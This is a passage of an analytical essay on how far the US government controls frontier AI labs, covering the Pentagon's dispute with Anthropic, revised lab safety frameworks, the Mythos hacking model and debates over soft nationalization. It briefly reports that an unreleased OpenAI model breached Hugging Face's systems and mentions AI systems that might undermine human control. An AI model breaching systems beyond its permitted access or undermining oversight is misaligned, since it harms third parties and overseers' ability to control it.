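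The dates make it unlikely that the order caused the changes in the models. OpenAI released GPT-5 15 days after Trump signed it, too soon to have retrained a model. Google and xAI had released the two top-scoring models before he signed. Anthropic had trained Claude on traits such as political objectivity since early 2024 and had published bias assessments since February 2025. Meta, which was not among the four labs with a $200 million Pentagon agreement, said in April 2025 that it was trying to remove a left-leaning bias from Llama 4.

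Labs also had a commercial reason to avoid appearing politically biased, since people of every political persuasion pay for chatbots. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images of figures such as the Founding Fathers, possibly because Google had overcorrected for racial bias. The conservative backlash that Brookings describes came more than a year before the order and showed every lab the risk.

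The order probably hastened the testing and publicity. Bloomberg Government's *Defining AI Bias Challenges Companies Under New Trump AI Plan* (2025) reported that the administration's plans were "jolting" companies into checking their systems for anything officials might call bias. Anthropic published its results a month after Sacks accused it of promoting "woke AI", which gave it an obvious reason to show that Claude was neutral. It had recently added instructions on even-handedness to its Claude app, but customers building on the model could set other values. An agency using Claude through a cloud provider would not automatically have received those instructions, which is odd if the aim was to satisfy federal buyers.

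The labs' tests also measure something different from what the administration seems to want. A model scores highly on Anthropic's test if it argues both sides of a dispute equally well. The order names diversity programmes as an example of ideological dogma. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) pointed out that this treats the government's own position on a contested issue as neutral. Neither lab reported training its model to agree with that position.

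### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a lab's own document on how it will test for catastrophic risks and what safeguards it will apply. None of the revisions described here cites a federal demand.

OpenAI loosened its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version, OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed even a "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI said it also moved the risk of political persuasion from the framework to its ordinary rules on misuse. These changes came before the Pentagon agreement, and a lab with no government customers would have faced the same competition.

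Google strengthened its safety framework on the same day it dropped the weapons pledge. It added recommendations for protecting models from theft and a section on AI systems that might deliberately undermine human control. A lab can evidently relax its rules on military use without weakening those on catastrophic risk.

The timing of Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy makes the change look more suspicious. The company had promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. CP24 (2026) called the announcement surprising and noted that it came in the same week as the Pentagon dispute.

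Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies finished only after stronger models had appeared.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so other labs were unlikely to face the same limits.
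- Some safeguards were beyond any one company. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable foreign hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

The Pentagon had asked for changes to the usage policy, which is a separate document, and nothing in the court record suggests that Hegseth mentioned the pause. Holden Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite inside Anthropic for about a year. Anthropic's public log of revisions to the policy contains no reference to a government demand up to May 2026 (Anthropic, 2023). A company might not disclose such a demand, but the long preparation is good evidence that the two events coincided by chance.

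Commentators disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when it would be dangerous. GovAI stressed in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard and now had to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models. In April, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause if it thought it should.

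Washington did influence the rewrite, by not imposing safety rules on AI labs. Anthropic had hoped that governments would eventually require similar safeguards at every lab. If they had, pausing would not have let rivals pull ahead. But the lack of federal rules affects a lab with no government contracts just as much, so this was not an effect of dependence.

Other governments have had a more direct effect by making laws. The Frontier Governance Framework, a second document that OpenAI published in May 2026, explains how the company meets California's law on frontier models and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). Those duties apply whether or not OpenAI sells anything to either government.

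OpenAI's next revision followed problems with its own models. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra. Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems. Eleven days after the announcement, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 3 August, the White House had finished its secret framework for testing hacking ability, so officials may have had some part in the decision, but the breach is enough to explain it.

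The government can also influence these documents less directly, through federal standards. OpenAI draws on the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and Google uses it as the basis for its annual responsible AI report. The administration's July 2025 plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from that framework. If NIST does so, labs that follow the framework may stop checking for problems related to some of these topics without anyone asking them to.

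### Research with government partners

The nuclear-risk classifier is the clearest case of safety research that depended on the government, because Anthropic built it from the nuclear weapons agency's list of warning signs. But Anthropic wanted the classifier too, so the project was cooperation rather than a concession to officials.

Work on cyber defence has grown more, and for reasons beyond government demand. The labs' models became good at finding software flaws largely because they became good at programming, which many customers pay for. Banks and hospitals want protection whether or not the government does. In the month before it published its July principles, OpenAI set up partnerships that gave EU institutions and eight countries, including Japan, Germany and France, access to its cyber models. OpenAI says its cybersecurity plan drew on conversations with large companies as well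 as federal and state experts.

The June order on testing new models may shift research further in this direction. It covers only models that are good at hacking, so a lab with a limited number of safety testers has a reason to assign more of them to hacking risks and fewer to, say, biology. No lab has reported doing this.

In biology, OpenAI has given selected American and allied agencies wider access to its GPT-Rosalind model for public health and biodefence. In physics and other sciences, the main partner is the Energy Department. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI, and the department soon announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Government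 scientists give the labs difficult problems and expert criticism, which probably helps them develop scientific models faster, but drug companies would pay for much of the same work.

OpenAI did not publish budgets or staff numbers for its cyber and biodefence programmes, but the Pentagon agreements allow a rough estimate of how much research government money could fund. Each agreement pays a lab at most $100 million a year. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing, that would support 100 researchers, provided the lab spent none of it on sales, support or security. Labs also add their own money, so the total could be larger.

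Government ties can also lead to research that officials did not request. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) describes a programme the company started in August 2026 to help the bodies that oversee security agencies understand and examine those agencies' use of AI. An agency that wanted fewer questions about its surveillance would probably not have requested such a programme.

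All of these projects are additions to the labs' research. A lab could also drop a study, such as one on how its models could help a government spy on its citizens, because the results might offend a customer. It would have no reason to announce that decision.

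## How far the government depends on the labs

A government that cuts off a lab also gives up the lab's models. The more it needs them, the less likely officials are to carry out a threat, which lowers p in the yield rule.

### What it costs to carry out a threat

Officials should carry out a threat to cut off a lab when

R > L × T + M

where R is what they expect to gain by doing it, L is their monthly loss from working without the model, T is the number of months they go without one, and M is the cost of moving to a replacement. R includes getting rid of terms they dislike and showing other labs what happens after a refusal.

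Hegseth's order of 27 February kept Claude in service for up to six months, which shortened T, the time the government would go without a model. In an invented example, a replacement takes seven months to install, switching costs $100 million, and each month without a model does $50 million of harm.

| How officials cut off the lab | Months without a model | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
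| At once | 7 | $450m |
| After a six-month phase-out | 1 | $150m |

If officials value the punishment at $200 million, they will impose it only with the phase-out. But a phase-out works best if the lab cooperates. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. His offers supported his claim that Anthropic was not holding the military hostage, but also made the threat cheaper to carry out.

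### Claude's use after the break

In mid-February 2026, an official conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Nine days later, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" while threatening to exclude Anthropic.

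The military reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran after President Trump had ordered agencies to drop it (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). Air Force Times reported that the military uses AI tools for tasks including choosing targets, planning operations and handling classified material. It quoted an expert who called the continued use of Claude "the clearest signal" of how much the Pentagon valued it.

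That signal is weaker than it seems, because the phase-out allowed the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The continued use shows that the Pentagon did not want to switch during a war, but it does not show that the Pentagon could never switch.

Michael's email of 4 March is better evidence that the Pentagon still wanted Claude. He wrote to Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designations, saying that they were "very close" to a deal and that he was "running out of time". Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Michael might still have thought both that Anthropic was a risky supplier and that Claude was worth having on the right terms.

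### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic gained a stronger position on 7 April, when it announced Project Glasswing. The project gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access too.

A lead in hacking ability is unusually valuable because it is temporary. If a model finds a flaw in a router that half the world's ministries use, the first government to learn of it can repair its own routers, or break into an adversary's, until somebody else finds the flaw. A rival model that can do this six months later is a poor substitute. By contrast, an agency that wants summaries of reports loses little by using the second-best model. In the cost rule, a lead in hacking makes L high even if T is short.

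Officials also had reason to worry about their own systems. In a test by Anthropic and American intelligence agencies, Mythos identified vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours, according to an official cited in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official's claim was more modest, since finding a flaw within hours does not mean that Mythos could exploit it in that time.

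On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, in talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". Around then, news reports said that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model and that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. By June the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for offensive operations, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*).

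NASA's reversal is easier to explain than the NSA's. NASA had cut off at least some of Anthropic's services after the president's order, but Lin's injunction suspended that order from 2 April, so the agency was free to return. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and the injunction did not affect the Pentagon's designation under Section 4713. If the reports are right, part of the Pentagon was relying on a supplier that the Pentagon's own head had excluded as a danger.

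This need did not prevent further penalties. In June, while the Commerce Department's export controls were suspending access to Anthropic's newest models, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026). The Commerce Department later restored access to Mythos 5 before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 has weaker safeguards, which suggests that officials wanted the defensive tool back quickly. They may also have restored it first because its users were a short list of known organisations, which are safer to readmit than the whole public.

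More than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the government to lift the controls. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reported. Anthropic had said much the same about Fable. The argument helps a lab that wants a ban lifted, but it also implies that the government can buy something similar elsewhere.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

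The Pentagon has largely replaced Claude, mainly with OpenAI's and xAI's models. In early June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline had passed about nine days earlier. It is unclear whether the Pentagon finished the move by the end of September.

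Michael said that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and picking out targets, had switched months earlier. On unclassified networks, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the GenAI.mil platform on 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He led the negotiations with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum against it, so he is not a neutral judge, and the Pentagon has not published a comparison.

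Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude on a home computer could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's tools for the difference. GenAI.mil did not let this user build agents or connect a model to an inbox. Claude would probably have been much less useful under the same limits, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is better.

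Smaller buyers dropped Claude faster. Within days of the ban, ten defence start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that by April, generals were calling small AI companies they had previously overlooked.

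Michael now says it was a mistake to rely on any single model, because the leading lab changes so often. A department that already runs three models can drop one with a much smaller L, T and M than in February. Anthropic's refusal therefore weakened the position of the next lab that refuses.

### Rival vendors and open-weight models

A lab can hold out for a restriction only if the government cannot get the same capability elsewhere without that restriction. OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to broader terms by May. Even if each of four labs independently had a 50% chance of refusing a demand, the chance that all four would refuse is only one in 16.

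The labs could improve those odds by agreeing to refuse together, but this might be illegal. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the District of Columbia paid them more. Labs seeking safety limits rather than money would have a more sympathetic case, but a court might still treat their agreement as a boycott by competitors.

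Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, further weaken the labs' bargaining position. The Pentagon could install one on its own computers and retrain it to refuse fewer requests, without negotiating a usage policy. Reflection and Nvidia, which both develop such models, were among the firms it approved in May. Open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by months, a lag that makes little difference for sorting supply records but could matter a great deal in cyber conflict.

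The government also controls the labs' access to their other customers. In June it kept Fable off the market for 19 days, although agencies were using Anthropic's models at the time. The Commerce Department can cut a lab off from all its foreign customers, whereas a lab that withholds a model from the NSA loses one customer.

### Whether a lab could leave the United States

A company that dislikes its government can sometimes move to another country. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could, without asking Congress, stop a frontier lab from moving.

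To escape American leverage, a lab would have to move its chips, money, staff and intellectual property. Renting from an American cloud provider abroad would not be enough, because Washington could put pressure on the provider. The essay identifies two main legal obstacles:

- Advanced chips fall under export rules, and carrying them out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them.
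- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, once he declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad.

Secrecy would not help, because smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier lab would need millions. If the lab left its chips behind, it would need new ones from manufacturers that rely on American equipment and software. It would also lose its American investors and the services of almost every large international bank, which would make it difficult even to pay salaries.

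The premise about chips is the strongest. Anthropic relies on Amazon and Google for computing power, and both are subject to American law. Even the Gulf data centres planned for OpenAI and xAI need American export licences.

The emergency-powers premise is weaker. An American company that is unhappy with its own government is not obviously a threat from abroad. The act also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they stopped the government from banning TikTok. Nobody knows whether a model's weights would qualify, and the exemption leaves out some material that export law already controls. Redwood Research argues that a ruling against President Trump's tariffs under the same act does not undermine the premise, because tariffs are taxes, whereas the act is meant for blocking transactions.

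A lab might therefore win in court and still fail to leave, because a company with frozen accounts could run out of money before the ruling. The June export controls, which Anthropic obeyed despite their doubtful legal basis, also support the essay's conclusion, because officials who restricted foreigners' use of a model for a few weeks would hardly let the whole company move abroad.

Redwood Research's claim about political will is a forecast, since no frontier lab has tried to leave. The claim is most convincing for a sudden departure. A lab could gradually hire more people in London or Zurich without provoking anyone, but it would still be subject to American law while its chips, customers and shareholders stayed in the United States. Hinting that it might leave therefore gives a lab little bargaining power.

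Individual researchers can leave much more easily. Redwood Research thinks their knowledge alone is probably not enough to compete. Anthropic is a partial counterexample. Its founders left OpenAI and caught up with it, but they had American chips and investors.

### Staff and know-how

The government could seize a lab's computers and still be unable to build the next model. The blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that much of what matters is tacit knowledge, such as which experiments to trust, why a training run failed, and who can repair a fragile system. Officials cannot confiscate this knowledge or make a researcher try hard.

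In the essay's scenario, officials force a lab to retrain a model so that it refuses less. At first, employees only stop working late and write more memos to protect themselves. Then three or four important researchers resign, and the reorganisation that follows slows other teams. Investors begin to worry about political risk, so the lab finds it harder to pay for computing. The lab has fallen behind by the time the government gains control of it.

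No government has tested this thought experiment. Its first steps are plausible because many senior researchers are rich, could find another job within days and often chose their employer for its mission. The later steps are less certain because a lab with tens of billions of dollars in the bank could recover from losing several good people, and government money might replace money from nervous investors. The government also has some leverage over staff because many need visas.

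Employee resistance has had mixed results. Google employees helped end the company's work on Project Maven in 2018 but could not stop its classified Gemini deal in 2026. About 4,000 signed the petition against Maven, nearly seven times as many as signed the letter against the Gemini deal, even though Google had about half as many staff in 2018.

In March, OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, even though their employers stood to gain from a rival's exclusion. The brief showed that support for Anthropic's position extended beyond the company, but the employees signed only for themselves, and Google made its classified deal the following month.

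OpenAI changed more when it added the ban on intentional domestic surveillance to its Pentagon contract. Staff weren't the contract's only critics, so the change can't be credited to them alone. Still, employees seem better able to change the terms of military work than to stop it.

A lab's staff constrain both its managers and the government. If Amodei had accepted the Pentagon's terms and some of his staff had left in protest for another American lab, the country would have kept their skills, but the Pentagon would have weakened the supplier that had just agreed to its terms.

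Automation may erode this protection, as jhallard recognises. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce. If 15 executives ran a largely automated lab, officials could use tools that work well on executives, such as board seats and personal liability. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, though that is not the same as choosing which experiments to run. A government that waits a few years might find the labs much easier to control.

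### When dependence protects a lab and when it invites control

The Pentagon could keep using Claude throughout the dispute because Anthropic cannot switch off a model it has delivered. A lab's bargaining power comes from its next model, which the government can get only if the lab keeps working and agrees to supply it. By jhallard's estimate, a seized model would fall behind the leading models within a quarter, and within a year it might be worse than what hobbyists can run at home. Mutual dependence therefore protects a lab best when the government keeps needing new models and cannot buy equally good ones elsewhere.

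The officials who need the model must also have a say in the decision. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of Anthropic, "We trust Anthropic" and "They've done what we asked." The next day, Michael posted that the company was still a supply-chain risk, Curi reported. The NSA's need for Mythos gave the agency a reason to want good relations with Anthropic, but it did not make Michael's office bear the loss if relations were bad. L has little effect in the cost rule if one office makes the threat and another bears the loss.

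Officials are more likely to seek control over a lab if they expect to depend on it for a long time. Suppose they would need 18 months to pass a law that let them direct the lab's work. If they expect rivals to catch up in six months, the law would come too late to be worth passing. If they expect the lab to stay ahead for three years, the law would give them 18 months of control over something nobody else could supply.

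A lab that threatens to withhold an essential model strengthens the case for such a law, and even an honest refusal can look like a threat. Hegseth considered using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic because he wanted Claude. He would have had no reason to compel a supplier he could do without. Trump's June memorandum to national security agencies reflects the same worry about suppliers in general.

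Anthropic's offer to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier was therefore safer than it looked, because although it gave up bargaining power, it also gave officials less reason to take over the company. A lab far ahead of its competitors would be in much greater danger of a takeover if it refused both to sell on the government's terms and to help officials find a substitute.

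## The arguments for independence and for creeping state control

Some researchers think officials can get most of what they want from a lab by combining smaller measures, without taking it over. Others think that private revenue, the courts and the government's own need for the models leave labs free to refuse government demands. Whether officials should have such control is a separate question.

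### Soft nationalization

Cheng and Katzke, who work on AI governance, described "soft nationalization" in 2024. They were responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected the government to merge the labs into a single project like the one that built the atomic bomb. Cheng and Katzke thought this unlikely. The government would have to fight companies worth more than a trillion dollars, and it might destroy the competition that had put America ahead. Their own forecast rests on three premises:

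1. As AI improves, officials will worry more about national security.
2. The more they worry, the more control over the labs they will seek.
3. They can get enough control from a mix of partial measures, without owning the labs.

Officials will therefore add measures step by step and take ownership only as a last resort.

The first premise has held up well. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and President Trump signed his order on testing new models less than two months later. But Hegseth had already demanded "any lawful use" in January, so fear of new capabilities does not explain all of the government's actions.

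The record on the second premise is mixed, and a president's politics can evidently outweigh the trend. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, although models had improved a great deal since it was issued. In September 2026, three months after restricting two labs' models, the White House settled for voluntary promises, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

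Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen groups of possible measures, which makes the third premise easier to check. The table compares some of them with what has happened.

| Measure foreseen in 2024 | What has happened | In force in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Government contracts for AI | The Pentagon has agreements with several labs | Yes |
| Early access to new models | Labs give it voluntarily | Yes |
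| Lists of approved customers | Officials approved Mythos 5's first users in June and reportedly other lists since | Unclear |
| Bans on foreign customers | The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No, lifted on 30 June |
| Permanent officials inside labs | None known, though Anthropic engineers reportedly work inside the NSA | No |
| Permission for large training runs | None known | No |
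| Government seats on boards | None known | No |

Officials have gained some power over products and customers, but no publicly known power over training or management. The forecast was also easy to meet. It had no dates, and with thirteen groups of measures to choose from, almost any active government would have used a few.

Ownership may not stay a last resort either. In June 2026 there were reports that senior officials had held preliminary talks with labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about taking shares or part of the profits. Adam Thierer discusses them in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, and uses "soft" nationalization to mean this kind of stake. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. These proposals are partly about sharing wealth, so they don't refute Cheng and Katzke.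 A government could buy shares for the money and still use other tools for control.

### When a request works like an order

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, made a sharper forecast. When the President signed the June order, Ball argued that its voluntary testing would really be compulsory licensing. By 26 June he considered himself proved right, as he wrote in Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Adam Conner reaches a similar conclusion in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, as the work of a think tank usually opposed to Trump. Their shared argument has three premises:

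1. A lab that ignores a request risks a formal order.
2. Labs therefore treat requests as orders.
3. Officials will keep making requests.

The evidence for the first premise is a single case, the letter that took Fable off the market, and Anthropic and Sacks disagree about whether officials had asked for anything beforehand. OpenAI's behaviour supports the second premise. Altman announced the limited launch of GPT-5.6 as "bad news" and said it was happening at the government's request, which is not how a chief executive would normally describe the company's own choice.

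The third premise is the hardest to test because so much is secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework for reviewing models was still unpublished on 13 October. There is no public report of a second letter like the one to Anthropic. Ball's forecast therefore fits the events of June very well, but the months since then provide much less evidence. The forecast would fail if a lab declined a review, released a powerful model anyway and suffered no consequences, but no lab is known to have tried this.

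The Cairo Review article predicts that state control will grow in stages: the government first sees what labs are doing, then sets conditions on releases, and finally brings labs into classified work and directs some of their capacity. Events have not followed that order. Anthropic was doing classified work before anyone restricted its releases, and compulsory reporting, which belongs to the first stage, ended in January 2025. Officials seem to have used whatever power was available in each crisis, which Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

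### Whether separate measures add up

One objection to the idea of creeping control is that no single actor is doing it, and officials disagree too much to be carrying out a plan. In September the Commerce Secretary praised Anthropic while the Pentagon kept it excluded. The NSA used Mythos, and a phone call from Sacks helped delay the order on testing.

But uncoordinated threats can be just as costly for a lab. Suppose five agencies each have an independent 10 percent chance of punishing a lab for some decision, and each penalty would cost $1 billion. The chance that at least one acts is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵), and the expected loss is $500 million. If one official controlled all five penalties and had a 10 percent chance of imposing them together, the expected loss would also be $500 million, though the full $5 billion loss would be more likely and smaller losses less likely.

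Divisions between agencies do help a lab in another way, because a friendly agency can argue for it and make the others less likely to act. They also make the damage easier to undo. The GSA restored Anthropic's products after five weeks, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls after 18 days. The Pentagon's exclusion and the June memorandum to national security agencies have lasted longer. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, the memorandum also bars suppliers from modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. Some measures have accumulated, mostly in military work, where the government is the customer.

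### The case that labs remain independent

The opposite argument has four premises, which different people defend:

1. Labs get most of their revenue from private customers.
2. Courts stop officials from doing much greater damage than ending a contract.
3. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and kept growing.
4. The government needs the labs' models, so it hesitates to harm the labs.

If all four are true, a lab can refuse a demand that it strongly opposes.

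The first is true of Anthropic and probably of OpenAI, though less so of xAI's parent, SpaceX. But revenue shares measure only the government's leverage as a customer. In June it cut Anthropic off from private customers, and a high private share makes a lab more vulnerable to that threat.

Just Security argued a strong version of the second premise, predicting that courts would immediately stop any compulsory permit system with no plausible basis in a statute. The Commerce Department's letter on Fable cited a statute, so the prediction was not strictly wrong, but officials lifted the controls before any court ruled on them. The podcaster Rob Wiblin was more accurate in March, when he expected Anthropic to win an injunction. It won one a day after he recorded his episode. He also hoped for a precedent that would protect the whole industry. Judge Lin's ruling partly provides one, but the D.C.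 Circuit's decision weakens it.

On the third premise, Anthropic did keep growing, though the injunction shielded it from the widest ban. It refused contract terms but obeyed the Commerce Department's letter on releases. It could keep selling Claude to others after losing the Pentagon as a customer, but ignoring an export order might have brought criminal penalties.

The government needed Claude, but not for long. In March the Pentagon was offering senior leaders extensions beyond the six-month phase-out, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). By September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other models.

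### What Anthropic's refusal taught the other labs

Anthropic's survival could encourage other labs to refuse, or its punishment could frighten them into agreeing. Scott Alexander argued for the second in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, writing that if American companies did not protest loudly, it would be because they feared being next. But some companies did protest. Wiblin counts Microsoft and OpenAI among those who supported Anthropic's case, although OpenAI's staff signed only for themselves. Supporting a rival in court is also much less risky than refusing the same contract term, and no other lab is known to have refused it.

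The dispute changed two terms in the yield rule in opposite directions. It raised p, because other labs learned that the Pentagon carries out its threats, and it lowered C, because they learned that a lab with strong private sales can survive a narrow exclusion. As an invented example, a lab might have believed in January that refusing carried a 30 percent chance of losing $3 billion, an expected loss of $900 million. It might now expect an 80 percent chance of losing $500 million, an expected loss of $400 million. For such a lab, Anthropic's example lowers the expected loss from refusing. A lab with less private revenue, or with a parent company that sells rockets to the Pentagon, would calculate differently.

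The labs may also have learned that how they negotiate matters. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, told Axios that somebody could probably have obtained limits equivalent to Anthropic's by discussing them in the right way. OpenAI's contract gives this some support, since the Pentagon accepted a ban on intentional domestic surveillance days after punishing Anthropic. Wiblin adds that the Pentagon accepted the same conditions for ending the contract. If Luckey is right, labs have real freedom to keep some of their limits, but it depends on officials' goodwill and on negotiating quietly without making officials appear to lose.

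In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, Ball predicted that investors would charge all American AI companies more for capital because the government might target any of them next. The size of Anthropic's planned share sale is evidence against a large effect, though nobody knows what price the shares would have fetched without the dispute.

### China as a benchmark

State control is more complete in China. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could sway opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The rules do not cover research or internal use that never reaches the public. The James Madison Institute, an American think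 tank, describes this as a registration process that turned into licensing and gave the state a veto over what AI products may output.

On 16 October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover installing a restricted model abroad but not foreigners' use of it through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

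| Element | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before public release | Compulsory for services that could sway opinion | Voluntary review, which labs may not feel free to decline |
| What reviewers look for | Forbidden content, including political content | Hacking ability |
| Publication of the rules | Published | Framework still secret in October |
| Research and internal use | Exempt | Largely outside the June order |
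| Installing a model abroad | Controlled for listed technologies under the draft | The Commerce Department can demand a licence by letter |
| Foreigners' use over the internet | Outside the draft | Barred for two models from 12 to 30 June |
| Appeal to independent courts | Very limited | Available, though narrow under export law |

China controls what reaches its own public much more than the United States does, but for 18 days the American government restricted foreign users more than China now proposes to. Under the Chinese draft, an engineer in Toronto could keep using a restricted Chinese model through its website, whereas the June letter cut off the same engineer's access to Fable. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who writes on AI safety, as claiming that the United States restricts its frontier AI more than China does. The claim was true of foreign access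 in June, but never of political content or ordinary domestic launches.

China also has other ways to guide its labs, such as party channels, state-owned partners and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review article argues that Beijing has less need to seize a lab because it already has so many tools, and that a takeover might drive away the engineers who make the lab useful. American labs may have closer military ties than Chinese ones. They sell openly to the Pentagon, while the article finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved with the armed forces. However, Ball calls DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, "linked to the Chinese military", and China would be unlikely to disclose such ties.

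The James Madison Institute fears that America could follow the same path from registration to censorship. If officials can block a lab's revenue, they can first ask for safety tests and later for changes to a model's outputs. The United States has put political conditions on the models it buys, but there is no public report of it putting any on a model's release.

### The case for elected officials

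Luckey's argument for the Pentagon is about democracy:

1. People whom voters can remove should decide how the military uses force.
2. A supplier that limits lawful uses takes some of those decisions for itself.
3. Careful wording cannot avoid this, because somebody has to interpret the words.

Luckey therefore argues that the government should reject such limits, and told Fortune (2026) that the country would otherwise become a "corporatocracy". His third premise is the most persuasive. For example, even if a ban on autonomous weapons made an exception for defence, people could disagree about whether protecting an aircraft carrier off a hostile coast counts.

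The second premise is too broad as it stands. Ball points out that military suppliers routinely limit how customers use their products. Starlink's terms can exclude particular countries, and a manufacturer may certify a jet only for certain conditions. He thinks these limits are mostly technical or commercial, while Anthropic's felt more like policy, and he concedes that the military probably shouldn't accept policy limits from a company. But the distinction isn't clear-cut, since Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was largely technical and only its objection to surveillance was clearly about policy.

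Wiblin objects that voters' right to direct the army does not include a right to make a particular company help. He accepts that the Pentagon could have ended the contract. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say that the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll shows that the restrictions were popular, but voters still cannot reverse an unelected executive's decision.

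Luckey's argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to stop buying Claude, but much less reason to punish Anthropic. Ball suggested a purchasing rule that would have stopped contractors from accepting policy limits in classified work. This would have protected the military's authority without labeling anyone a security risk.

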